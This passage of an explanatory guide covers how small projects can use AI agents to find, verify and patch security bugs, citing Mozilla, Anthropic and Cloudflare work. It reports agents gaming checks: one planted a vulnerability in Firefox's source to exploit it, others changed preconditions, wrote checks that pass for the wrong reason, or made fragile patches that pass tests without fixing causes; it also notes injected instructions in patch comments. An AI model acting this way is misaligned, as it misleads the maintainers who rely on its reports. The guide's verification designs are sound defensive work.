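Runs also fail when the task is too broad. Grinstead warned against pointing an agent at a whole codebase, and ChatPRD recommends a narrower target if the agent stops after matching a few familiar patterns. It also suggests making several passes over the same code and having the agent trace the function calls that lead to the suspected bug. A library of 3,000 lines may be small enough for a single task, but in a larger project each run should start from one file. The agent should still be free to read other files, since the legend bug depended on several distant parts of the browser.

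## How findings are checked before a person reads them

False positives take so long to rule out that they made Mozilla's GPT-4 trials impractical, so its later pipeline checks each finding twice before an engineer sees it. Suppose a maintainer leaves an agent running unattended over a weekend and it returns thirty wrong findings. If each takes two hours to rule out and the maintainer has one three-hour evening a week for the project, ruling them all out would take twenty weeks.

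### A crash, then a second agent

The first of Mozilla's two checks is mechanical, so the agent can't pass it by writing a persuasive report. The harness runs the agent's test case in Mozilla's fuzzing build of Firefox, with AddressSanitizer turned on. As Grinstead told Help Net Security, "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't", and if the agent doesn't, it has to keep working.

A finding can still pass for the wrong reason. According to PyPI, Mozilla's tool for the JavaScript engine looks for the word "AddressSanitizer" in the error output, so a script that only printed that word would presumably pass. A more likely problem is that the agent changes the conditions the browser runs under.

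Mozilla has a verifier review each finding. According to Vo, the verifier looks for edited source code, unrealistic settings and invalid assumptions. It also checks that the report makes sense, according to Lenny's Newsletter. The review is meant to catch tricks such as one in which an agent added a vulnerability to Firefox's source code so that it could exploit it.

A small project can block that trick without a second agent by running each test case on a fresh build from a copy of the source that the agent can't change. Mozilla can't rely on this alone because some of its searches need edited code. In one of the 12 bugs it made public early, the agent had patched Firefox's colour picker to act as if a user had chosen a colour, which a test can't otherwise automate. Mozilla needs a verifier that can tell a patch like this, which imitates something a real user might do, from one that creates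 a fake bug by removing a safety check.

Functions that exist only for testing raise the same difficulty. Rejecting every bug report whose test case uses one would have excluded the UnloadObject bug, which was real. It is better to tell the verifier to check whether the bug would still exist without the function.

### Mozilla's false positives

Grinstead told Help Net Security in May that Mozilla had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total. Most came from an agent changing a precondition, such as turning on a preference meant for testing or using a private interface that web pages can't reach. Each time, the engineers updated the harness to prevent similar cases. A small project can do the same by adding a line to the verifier's instructions whenever a false positive gets through.

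Mozilla's pipeline found roughly 345 of the security bugs fixed in April. Even if all the false positives came from that batch, they would make up only about 4% of it. The rate is so low partly because Mozilla counts memory errors as security bugs without building exploits for them. Counting only exploitable bugs as true positives would give a higher false-positive rate for the same findings.

### A real crash, a security flaw and a working attack

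"The AI found a vulnerability" can mean that the program misbehaves, that the misbehaviour matters for security, or that an attacker could exploit it, and each claim needs different evidence.

AddressSanitizer shows almost conclusively whether a crash is real. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on FFmpeg several hundred times and had found no false positives when they wrote. All 112 earlier reports to Mozilla also described real bugs.

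Whether a bug matters for security depends on who controls the input and what they would gain. The zlib crash was real but unlikely to matter. A model can give a first opinion on whether a bug matters. As a last step, Carlini and colleagues gave each report to a new agent and asked it to confirm that the bug was "real and interesting", which removed valid bugs that would affect one user in a million. They also had outside experts review 198 vulnerability reports. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. That agreement is high, but if the experts saw the model's rating before giving their own, they may have been more inclined to agree with it.

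Showing that an attacker could use a bug takes the most work. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this separately from showing that the bug exists. Its proof of vulnerability is a test that makes the program break a security rule, while its proof of exploitability is an attack on a running system that gives the attacker a new ability, such as reading a file or crashing the service. Reading one byte past the end of a block of memory would be enough to prove a vulnerability, even though an attacker may have no use for it.

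They ran the system on 50 widely used open-source projects. Its pattern-matching rules flagged 17,574 suspicious places in the code, and agents then produced accepted proofs of vulnerability for 1,212 of them and proofs of exploitability for 510. The share of proven vulnerabilities that were also proven exploitable varied a lot by language. Adding up the project figures gives 98 out of 605 (16%) for the 12 projects written in C and 206 out of 330 (62%) for the 12 written in Python. Much of the difference is probably because compilers and operating systems have many defences against memory errors, while a Python server that can be tricked into running a stranger's command often has no other protection.

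A failed attack is only weak evidence that a bug is harmless. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a FreeBSD flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Compilers often place a marker value, called a stack canary, beside such blocks so that the program can detect the overflow and stop. FreeBSD's compiler setting added canaries only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and this block was an array of integers, so it had no canary. Someone reading the source might have expected one, and the researchers noticed it was missing only because the model tried to build an attack.

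Most maintainers don't need to find out what else an outsider could do with a crash in their own code. Once they know the crash is real and an outsider can supply the input that causes it, fixing it is usually quicker than investigating further.

### How much a separate check helps

Mozilla hasn't published a comparison of its pipeline with and without the verifier. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison, using 192 bug reports on seven programs, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. Half were true and half false, and each half came equally from a language model and from people using the projects' bug trackers.

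The researchers gave every report to Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, and to Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex. They asked each agent to produce a working test case or declare that one was impossible, and checked every test case by hand. They also tried their own system, AnyPoC, with the same agents and models. In AnyPoC, an analyser checks the report's claims against the source code, a generator writes and runs the test case, and a checker reruns it in a fresh environment without access to the generator's reasoning.

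| Setup | Test cases produced | Valid test cases | False reports rejected (of 96) | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 186 | 43 | 4 | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 82 | 62 | 82 | $5.02 |
| Codex alone | 169 | 47 | 14 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 67 | 61 | 92 | $2.61 |

Claude Code and Codex could run code in every setup, so that ability doesn't explain the difference. On their own, they nearly always produced something, even when there was no bug to find. Some invalid test cases were separate programs that imitated the suspicious code without running the real software. Others called internal functions with data the software would never pass to them, or failed with an error unrelated to the bug. Without a fixed success condition such as an AddressSanitizer report, the agents had to decide for themselves whether they had succeeded.

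The comparison favours AnyPoC in one respect, because the researchers took the model-written false reports from those AnyPoC had already rejected. They didn't select the 48 false reports from bug trackers this way, and the gap there is just as clear. AnyPoC rejected 40 of them with Claude Code, compared with 3 for Claude Code alone, and 47 with Codex, compared with 8 for Codex alone. Newer models may be more likely to report failure than the two tested, which are about a year old.

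AnyPoC also rejected 28 of the 96 true reports with Claude Code and 33 with Codex. A strict check will probably reject some real bugs, so a maintainer could keep the rejected findings and check them again with a better model.

The analyser caught 72% of the false reports that AnyPoC rejected, before any test case was built. According to one report, Wasmtime, a program written in Rust, broke the language's rules by copying zero bytes from an empty address. The analyser compared two versions of Rust's documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report. It makes sense to have an agent check a report's facts first, since this takes less work than building a test case.

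Even a good check can leave a long list if true reports are rare. Over their whole project, Zhao and colleagues' model wrote about 2,700 reports, which yielded 121 new bugs, or about one for every 22 reports. If a maintainer had 1,000 reports, of which 50 were true, Codex alone would turn them into about 850 test cases at the rates in the study, and only about 24 would be valid. AnyPoC with Codex would produce about 73, of which 32 would be valid. The maintainer would have far fewer to review, but more than half of those would still be wrong.

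### Planted secrets

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they lose AddressSanitizer's near-perfect check when they look for logic bugs, where the program runs as written but doesn't do what its designers intended. In January 2026 the maintainers of telnetd, a remote-login program, disclosed a logic bug that caused no memory error for AddressSanitizer to detect. An attacker could choose a user name that telnetd passed to the login program, which then treated it as an option to skip the password check. The flaw exposed over 212,000 devices on the internet, according to Shakevsky and colleagues.

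Their solution is to hide a random secret in the test system and accept a finding only if the secret turns up where it shouldn't. A small program sets the challenge and checks the result, while the agent attacks over the network from a separate container. For example:

- **Reading files:** the program puts the secret in a file on the server, and the agent has to return it.
- **Running commands:** the program leaves a script on the server that would write the secret to a second file. The agent has to make the server run the script.
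- **Making the server send requests:** the agent receives the secret and has to get the server to send it to a listener on the internal network. A message sent directly by the agent doesn't count.
- **Bypassing the login:** a proxy in front of the protected pages returns the secret if a request gets through without a login.

The agent can't pass the check by guessing a long random secret or by writing a convincing explanation. A maintainer reviews each checking program once instead of reviewing every finding. The test system also needs review, because a copy of a web application with its login accidentally switched off would produce many false positives that pass the check.

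Antiproof has no such condition for cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets their own JavaScript to run in another user's browser. A maintainer could add one by having an automated browser, logged in as a test user, open the page that the agent has attacked. The finding would pass if a secret from that user's session reached a listener. This check would still miss scripts that run only after a click that the automated browser doesn't make.

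### One user reading another's record

The login test above doesn't catch a common kind of access-control error, in which a user logs in properly and then reads someone else's data. A project can test for this with two accounts. Before each run, a script saves a record containing a new random string in Alice's account. The agent gets Bob's password and the address of the application, but no access to the database or the server's files. If the agent returns the string, the script repeats the agent's requests on a fresh copy of the application with a new string, which rules out a string left over from an earlier run.

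This is one of the easier conditions for a small web application to adopt, since it needs only a script and a test server. It has several gaps:

- It misses changes. Bob might be able to delete Alice's record without being able to read it, so the script should also check that the record is still there and unaltered.
- It misses smaller leaks, such as an error message that reveals whether Alice has an account.
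- It covers only the roles that someone has set up. An application with guests, members, moderators and administrators needs a test for each boundary between them.
- It can raise a false alarm if the application is supposed to share that kind of record. The maintainer has to decide who may see what before the agent starts.

### Rules that must always hold

Some flaws break a rule that a program can check while it runs. Shakevsky and colleagues add such rules to the software as assertions, which are lines of code that stop the program if a condition is false. Breaking a rule then causes a crash that the harness can detect, much as AddressSanitizer crashes a program when it finds a memory error. In a shop's software, an assertion could require that no refund exceeds the original payment.

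Another rule is that a value should stay the same when it is saved and loaded again. A flaw in Git, the version-control system, arose because the code that wrote its configuration file and the code that read it treated escape characters differently. Attackers had exploited the flaw, according to a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A test of this rule could write any value the agent suggests, read it back and fail if the two differ. The agent then only has to find a value that changes. Working out what an attacker could do with the change is a separate job, and often the attacker could do nothing.

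If the maintainer doesn't know which rules to write, a model can propose them. *SmartPoC* (2025) tests this on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. A model inserts the checks, but whether a finding passes depends on how the contract behaves when it runs. Experts agreed with 98.3% of the confirmed findings in one set of contracts and 98.7% in another. These figures don't show how many real flaws the checks missed. A model can also write a check that passes for the wrong reason, or redefine one of the contract's functions so that the attack succeeds. A maintainer should read the checks before trusting the results.

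The main weakness of rules is that they catch only what somebody thought to forbid. A shop could enforce its refund limit perfectly and still send a refund to the wrong customer.

### Two implementations that should agree

When two programs implement the same standard, a maintainer can give both the same input and compare the results. This suits cryptography, where one library should normally accept a signature or certificate if another does. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found mistakes in widely used cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages. If one library accepts a forged certificate and another rejects it, the harness has clear evidence of a flaw.

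The comparison can also be between two inputs to the same program. Zhao and colleagues describe a bug that made Firefox process certain numbers stored as text more slowly than it should, though it still gave the right answer. AnyPoC's test case ran the same operation 200,000 times on an affected value and 200,000 times on an ordinary one. The runs took 165 milliseconds for the affected value and 5 milliseconds for the ordinary one.

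Comparing two implementations misses any mistake they share, for example because their developers misread the standard in the same way. It also produces false positives where the standard allows either behaviour. And it rarely catches cryptographic misuse, in which a program calls a sound library incorrectly. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, needs a number called a nonce that must never repeat with the same key. If a program reuses a nonce, two correct libraries will still produce identical output, so the comparison will pass even though the encryption is no longer safe.

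For misuse, a rule works better, such as having the test version of the program record every combination of key and nonce and stop if one repeats. Another option is to give the agent encrypted messages without the key and require it to return the decrypted text. Neither method reliably exposes a weak random-number generator, because its output can look normal in a short test.

### Python, JavaScript and Rust

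An error message is a poor success condition in Python or JavaScript. Programs in these languages raise exceptions for many kinds of bad input, and a web framework usually catches them and returns an error page. An agent that had to cause an exception would find plenty, most of them harmless. A better condition is an outcome that an outsider must never be able to cause. For a library that unpacks archives, the condition might be that a file appears outside the chosen folder. For a library that parses text, it might be that an input under one kilobyte keeps the program busy for more than ten seconds. That time limit is arbitrary, and an attacker could still cause trouble by sending many inputs that each take nine seconds.

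Safe Rust rules out most memory errors when the program is compiled. If a program tries to read beyond the end of an array, Rust makes it panic, which normally stops the program or the task that caused it. A panic that a stranger can trigger may be a security flaw in a server, but is usually an ordinary bug in a command-line tool. A harness for Rust can count panics, but the maintainer has to specify which ones matter, and counting panics misses every flaw that produces a wrong result without causing one.

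Memory errors can occur even in memory-safe languages when code bypasses their protections, for example through Rust's unsafe keyword or Python's ctypes module. Carlini and colleagues reported one in a program for running virtual machines written in a memory-safe language. AddressSanitizer is useful for such code, so a maintainer can check it the same way as C code.

### Findings that no program can check

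Some findings have no test, and a second agent can only give an opinion on them. For example, the wallpaper bug in Firefox would have mattered only if the image decoder also had a flaw, so there was no complete attack to demonstrate.

A model's opinion can still help filter findings. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best techniques using language models removed 94–98% of false warnings from conventional code-analysis tools at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. The result may not apply to findings written by another model, which tend to come with a plausible argument that could sway the second agent. A maintainer can reduce that risk by giving the second agent only the claim and the source code, without the first agent's reasoning. Findings that pass should go on a separate list marked as unproven, to be read after those with a working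 test case.

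## Choosing what to scan and what it costs

A run costs money whether or not it finds anything, so it matters which code the agent looks at. In 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, started by giving one agent a whole codebase and asking it for vulnerabilities. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare's post from 18 May, explains that its engineers gave up this approach because the agent examined very little of the code, although it did report flaws.

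Part of the problem is the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. When an agent fills it, the harness usually compresses the older material into a summary, which may leave out a promising suspicion. Cloudflare estimated that one session on a 100,000-line codebase usefully covers maybe 0.1% of what an attacker could target before the window fills.

That estimate is rough but plausible. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about ten tokens a line, reading 100,000 lines would take a million tokens. That would fill the context window of Anthropic's larger models, leaving an agent no room to test anything. A 3,000-line library needs only about 30,000 tokens, so a very small project can ignore this problem.

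A single agent also follows one idea at a time, while a search for vulnerabilities requires thousands of small, separate investigations. Cloudflare still found an ordinary coding agent useful when a researcher already had a lead. The size of the task is a bigger problem than the tool, since Carlini and colleagues got their results from Claude Code by giving each agent one file.

### Ranking the files

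Most files contain no flaws worth finding. Anthropic's first scan of Firefox, with Claude Opus 4.6, produced about one report for every 54 C++ files and one vulnerability for every 270. A project that can't afford to scan everything needs a way to decide which files to scan first.

Carlini and colleagues had Claude rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet or checks who a user is gets a 5. They started with the highest-ranked files and worked down.

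Mozilla ranks source files using two scores. According to Vo, the prompt tells the model that it is a security expert, describes the kinds of source file in Firefox, and asks how likely each file is to have a memory-safety problem and how easily a web page could reach it. Large files that pages use directly, such as document.cpp, rank near the top. Grinstead called this step "very, very simple" in Lenny's Newsletter's *How I AI*.

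Separate scores are useful because a file can be risky in one way and safe in the other. In a C library that reads images, the code that decompresses an image scores high on both because it handles memory in complicated ways and strangers supply its input. A test program may be just as prone to memory errors, but no attacker can reach it. The file that reports the library's version number is easy to reach but contains almost no code that could go wrong. A maintainer could multiply the two scores and sort the files by the result. For a web application, the first score might be the likelihood of an access-control mistake, and the second how much of the code a visitor can reach without logging in.

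Mozilla also adjusts the order as results come in, based on how heavily earlier runs have explored a file and whether they kept finding known bugs. In May, the engineers said they chose targets using a mix of human judgement and automated signals. In a small project, the maintainer probably knows which file everyone is afraid to change and can move it to the top of the list.

Neither Anthropic's nor Mozilla's account compares ranked scanning with scanning files at random, so it isn't clear how much the scores help. Ranking can also repeat human oversights. The FreeBSD flaw with the missing stack canary had gone unnoticed for 17 years, and Carlini and colleagues suggested that one strength of models is searching files people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before". A model might give such a file a low score for the same reason, so a few runs on files from the lower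 half of the list are worthwhile.

### Many runs, one target each

Mozilla's temporary virtual machines, each searching one file, ran at the same time and wrote their findings to shared storage.

Disposable machines save time and also keep one run from affecting the next. An agent may edit the source code, change settings or leave a broken build behind, and on a reused machine the next agent would start with those changes. A small project can get the same protection by starting each run in a new container, and it can do the runs one after another. If each took an hour, fifty would take about two days on one computer.

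Separate targets reduce duplicates but don't eliminate them. Two agents that start from different files may follow the code to the same faulty function. Mozilla therefore compares findings with its known bugs, and Cloudflare merges findings with the same root cause into one record.

A maintainer can start looking for duplicates by comparing the crash reports, since AddressSanitizer lists the functions that were running when the program stopped. This isn't fully reliable, because one bug can crash a program in several places. A better check is to fix the first bug and rerun all the other test cases on the repaired program. Any that no longer crash were probably duplicates.

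### Cloudflare's staged harness

Cloudflare received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and used it on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Its harness divides the work by kind of attack as well as by location. Instead of asking for any vulnerability in a file, a prompt might ask for command injection (where an attacker's input ends up running as a command on the server) in one particular function. It would also say where untrusted data enters, and what earlier runs had covered. The harness has eight stages:

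1. Recon: agents read the code and write a guide to it, covering how to build it, where outsiders can send data and which parts look exposed. They also draw up the first list of tasks.
2. Hunt: about fifty agents work at once, each on one kind of attack in one area. They can compile and run test programs.
3. Validate: a different agent tries to disprove each finding. It can't report flaws of its own.
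4. Gapfill: areas that the hunting agents touched but didn't examine thoroughly go back on the list.
5. Dedupe: findings with the same root cause become one.
6. Trace: when a flaw is in a shared library, agents look through each program that uses the library to see whether an attacker's input can reach it.
7. Feedback: each flaw that an attacker can reach leads to new tasks in the affected programs.
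8. Report: an agent writes up the result in a fixed format that other software can search.

Gapfill exists because models tend to return to kinds of attack that have already worked. An agent that has found two buffer overflows may keep looking for a third and never check the login code. Cloudflare calls Trace the most important stage because it identifies which flaws an outsider could exploit.

Cloudflare tuned its harness to report too much rather than miss bugs. That is reasonable for a company with a security team and several stages of checking, but a lone maintainer should probably aim for fewer reports, even if that means missing some bugs. The post gives no bug count or cost, so readers can't tell whether its eight stages find more bugs per dollar than Mozilla's simpler method of dividing the work by file.

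Some of the design works on a small scale. A maintainer can write the Recon guide in an hour, or have a model draft it, and give it to every agent so that none has to work out the build again. A text file recording which kinds of attack each run tried in each area can replace much of Gapfill. Trace is harder for someone who maintains only the library, because they don't control the programs that use it. If those programs are open source, though, an agent can check two or three of the most popular ones. Dividing the work by kind of attack also suits web applications, where a flaw such as a missing permission check often involves several files.

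### Scanning each patch

Mozilla has to connect its pipeline to Firefox's continuous integration system, which automatically builds and tests each code change, before it can scan patches as planned. It isn't clear how far this work has got. Grinstead said in June that commits could be ranked with a method like the one for files, which suggests at least some work on patch scanning. But Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), published in July, describes the pipeline without mentioning patches, and Braun and Kerschbaumer didn't mention patch scanning in November. It may be running unannounced, but there is no published evidence of how well it works for Firefox.

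Scanning patches is still worthwhile in a small project. The person who wrote the change is available and remembers it, and a bug that never reaches a release doesn't need an advisory or an emergency update. The success condition can also be more precise, because the harness can run each test case on the program before and after the patch. If only the new version crashes, the patch is responsible. If both crash, the agent has found an older bug, which is also useful.

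The agent should start with the patch but be able to read the whole repository. The weakness behind FFmpeg's 65,536-slice bug dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code around it. An agent that saw only the lines changed in 2010 could easily have missed the older code that made them dangerous.

A busy project can skip patches that change only documentation and scan everything else once a week. The maintainer should look at patches from strangers before scanning them, because a comment in the code could contain instructions meant for the agent.

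### What Anthropic's scans cost

Carlini and colleagues gave costs for two large projects. A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000, or less than $20 a run, and produced several dozen findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000, which is about $20 to $33 a run if "several hundred" means between 300 and 500. These figures presumably cover only the model, not the outside experts Anthropic also paid to check reports.

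The run that found the most serious OpenBSD bug cost under $50. The bug was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. When some data goes missing, the receiving computer acknowledges the parts that have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. An attacker could send a false acknowledgement with a number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on the list and tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, which crashed the machine.

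Finding such a bug costs more than $50, because that figure covers only the run that succeeded. Nobody knew in advance which of the thousand runs that would be, so Anthropic had to pay for all of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the number "only makes sense with full hindsight".

A fairer cost figure depends on what a project wants. If "several dozen" means about 40 findings, each cost around $500. For a project that wanted only the TCP bug, the cost was close to $20,000.

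The same caution applies to the $1,000 that Ament and colleagues spent on each successful attack on Firefox, because their whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. They also spent around $100,000 on Google Chrome without getting a working attack.

### A budget for a library with 40 files

Suppose a maintainer has a C library with 40 source files. They rank the files and run an agent five times on each of the top ten. The 50 runs cost $1,000 at $20 each.

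Whether this is good value depends on how often a run succeeds. Assume the chance is 5%, which is similar to several dozen findings in a thousand runs on OpenBSD. If every run were independent, the chance that all 50 fail would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times. The chance of at least one find would be:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92, or 92%

At a 1% chance per run, the overall chance of finding a bug falls to about 39%. If the library has no bug that the model can find, the chance is zero however much the maintainer spends.

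The 92% is also too optimistic, because the runs aren't independent. Five agents with the same model, prompt and file will tend to try the same things. If the file has no bug, all five will fail. If it has an easy one, several will find it and the maintainer will get duplicates.

For example, if each file has a 10% chance of containing one bug, and each run on a file with a bug has a 50% chance of finding it, the average run still succeeds 5% of the time. But five runs on one file now have only a 9.7% chance of finding anything, because nine in ten files have no bug. Five runs on each of ten files have about a 64% chance of finding at least one bug. Those 50 runs still produce 2.5 successes on average, but they find only about one distinct bug.

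Under the same assumptions, two runs on each of the ten files give a 54% chance of a find for $400. The other three runs per file cost $600 and add only ten percentage points. Two runs on each of 25 files would cost the same $1,000 as the original plan and give an 86% chance, if the additional files were as likely to contain bugs. Those files ranked lower, so they are probably less likely to, but spreading the runs out is still a sensible way to start. Repeated runs make more sense on a file that is complex and exposed, where a bug may be so hard to find that most attempts miss it. Changing the prompt, the kind of attack or the model also makes repeated runs less alike.

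### The same budget at late-2026 prices

Vendors charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists output at five times the price of input for each current model. If the $20 runs reflect the Mythos Preview prices, their cost on newer models therefore falls in proportion to the price, whatever the mix of input and output.

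| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One run | Fifty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | $20.00 | $1,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $6.40 | $320 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $3.20 | $160 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1.60 | $80 |
| Open-weight model at an assumed price | $1 / $5 | $0.80 | $40 |

These figures assume that each model uses as many tokens as Mythos Preview did, but a newer model might use fewer by finding the bug sooner, or more by trying for longer before giving up. Discounts could lower the bill further. An agent sends much of the same text to the model at every step, and Anthropic charges only 5% of the normal input price when Opus 5.5 rereads text it has recently processed. Requests that can wait also qualify for a half-price service, which suits ranking better than hunting because a hunting agent needs each answer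 before it can take its next step.

Fable 5.2 is the strongest model in the table that anyone can buy, but its price may be misleading for this work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that safeguards pass many cybersecurity questions to less capable models, usually Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos at the same $8 and $40, but only vetted users have access. Opus 5.5 is therefore a more realistic basis for a small project's budget, although it also has safeguards.

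Open-weight models have no single price, since any company can host them and a project with suitable hardware can run them itself. The $1 and $5 in the table are only an example. The $1,000 that Ament and colleagues spent on each successful attack with GLM 5.3 is a poor guide to the cost of a scan, because the model worked for up to 48 hours and had to get past several of Firefox's defences. Building a test case for one memory error should usually cost much less.

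A model that is cheaper per run can cost more per successful run if it rarely works. If Fable 5.2 succeeded 5% of the time, it would cost $128 per successful run. Sonnet 5.5 would cost the same at a 1.25% success rate, and more at any lower rate.

Ranking adds very little to the cost, since Opus 5.5 can read all 40 files for 80 cents if they average 5,000 tokens each. Two runs on each of the top ten files would then cost $64, and checking the results with a second agent might add a few dollars per finding. After that, a project that changes its C code ten times a month could scan every patch once for about $32 a month. At these prices, the maintainer's time to deal with the findings is likely to cost far more than the scanning.

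## From a confirmed bug to a released fix

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's fixes, so April's 423 bugs come to an average of about four each. A lone maintainer with thirty confirmed bugs has over seven times as many, and also has to triage them, test the patches and manage the release.

The steps are much the same in any project. Someone checks that the bug is new, decides how urgent it is, writes a patch, reviews and tests it, and releases it. Models can help with most of this work, but they make mistakes that a maintainer needs to know about.

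### Duplicates and severity

Rerunning the test case on the newest development code is a sensible first step, because somebody may have fixed the bug since the last release. Anthropic reports the flaws its models find in open-source software to the maintainers and tracks them in a public ledger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a review for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

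A scan can also find the same bug many times. On 2 November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries, more than a fifth, as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that reports the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic has far more people to sort through these repeats than a small project does.

The next step is to rate the bug's severity, which determines how soon to fix it. Models tend to rate bugs too high. Among the ledger findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Outside experts had agreed with Claude much more often when Carlini and colleagues asked them to review 198 reports. Maintainers probably differ because they know more about the project, such as whether any real program calls the faulty function.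 The true gap may be wider, because most maintainer ratings come from published advisories, and maintainers are less likely to publish one for a bug that seems trivial.

A maintainer can rate a bug by asking who can trigger it, whether it needs an unusual setting, and what an attacker would gain. A bug that lets any uploaded picture make an image library overwrite memory should be fixed before the same mistake in an option that only the machine's owner can set. Mozilla normally fixes moderate and low-rated bugs too, partly as an extra layer of defence, but a small project may have to leave some unfixed for months.

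### When a patch covers only one place

Mozilla also uses an agent to write patches. According to Lenny's Newsletter, this agent often fixed only the place where the bug had shown up. Engineers reviewing the patch would agree with it but point out similar places in the code that also needed checking.

The agent works towards a test case that no longer crashes, and a test case usually follows only one route through the program. Suppose a library reads music files, which can contain a title, an artist and a comment. The file gives the length of each text, and three separate functions copy the texts into 64-byte blocks of memory without checking that they fit. The agent's test case is a file with a 70-byte title. Any of these patches would stop the crash:

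- The title function refuses texts longer than 64 bytes. A 70-byte artist still overflows.
- The library rejects every file with a title longer than 32 bytes. It can no longer open some files that used to work, and the artist and comment still overflow.
- All three functions use a new shared function that never copies more than 64 bytes. This fixes the mistake everywhere.

Firefox's table bug got past a narrow check like this because the cap on rowspan didn't cover a value of zero. A check in the function that stored the distance would have covered every case.

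Similar mistakes often occur close together, because programmers copy code and repeat their habits. Mozilla said its 20-year-old XSLT bug was one of several high-rated bugs it had fixed in that feature. After each fix, a maintainer can show an agent the patch and ask it to look for the same mistake elsewhere and write a test case for each one it finds. This should cost less than a new scan, because the agent starts with an example of the mistake.

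Some evidence also comes from outside Mozilla. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* describes tests that Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet ran at 1Password, the password-manager company. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to patch six complex, high-impact CVEs. In some runs the model had one attempt, in others it could check its patch with a validator and try again, and in others it explored freely. The researchers also varied the prompts, including how correct and complete their information was. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved.

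Both models had a low success rate. They often patched only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without addressing the cause. Sometimes they subtly changed what the program did. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix the known ones.

The test was hard because the six flaws were unusually complex and some prompts contained poor information, and stronger models have come out since. A missing length check in a small library should be much easier to fix. But Mozilla's engineers also saw that models tend to patch too little, so a maintainer should read every AI-written patch before merging it.

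### Two checks for a patching agent

Ben Asher and colleagues recommend giving a patching agent at least two automatic checks, one to confirm that the vulnerability is gone and another to confirm that the program still works. In their own research, they built tools that tried to trigger the original bug after each proposed fix, and separately ran the program's test suite to catch regressions (changes that break something that used to work). The agent can use the results to improve its patch. They report that this dramatically improves the output, though they give no figures.

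Both checks can miss problems. In the music library, rerunning the original test case would not reveal the overflow in the artist field. The test suite would miss damage to anything it doesn't cover, which in a small project may be most of the program. If the agent deleted the code that reads titles, the crash would disappear, and a test suite that never reads a title would still pass.

A maintainer can close some of these gaps with little effort. An agent can write variations on the test case, such as a much longer title or the same text in a different field. A script can run the old and new versions of the library on a few hundred ordinary music files and compare the results. If the results differ on a file that worked before, the patch has probably changed something it shouldn't have. The maintainer can also ask a fresh agent to find a way around the patch.

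Ben Asher and colleagues say a patch must pass both checks to be plausible, but they don't promise that it is then ready to merge. They advise maintainers to review it as carefully as one from any outside contributor. Review is easier if the agent keeps the patch small and leaves cleanup for later. Before merging, the maintainer should be able to explain what caused the bug and why the new code prevents it. If the only explanation is that the test case no longer crashes, the patch needs more work.

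### What made Anthropic's reports credible

Firefox's engineers told Ben Asher and colleagues that minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches had been key to trusting Anthropic's reports.

A test case is minimal if everything in it is needed to trigger the bug. An agent's first crashing web page might be 300 lines long. To shorten it, the agent can delete half the page and check whether the rest still crashes the browser. If it does, the agent leaves that half out; otherwise, it puts that half back and tries deleting something else. An engineer can often see the cause at a glance when only ten lines are left.

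A proof of concept goes further by showing what the bug allows someone to do. For a web application, it might be a short script that logs in as one user and retrieves another user's message. A detailed one also explains each step so that a maintainer can judge whether a real attacker could do the same.

A candidate patch can help maintainers even if they don't adopt it, because it shows where the reporter thinks the mistake is. Claude's patch in the first report was meant to help Mozilla find the root cause, and Mozilla wrote its own fixes.

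A small project can ask for all three in its security policy. It should also supply them when its own agent finds a bug in somebody else's library, since that maintainer will be just as wary of a report from a stranger. It helps to ask first which kinds of bug the other project wants reported. Mozilla told Anthropic which kinds it wanted, and Anthropic adjusted what it sent.

### Reports are outpacing fixes

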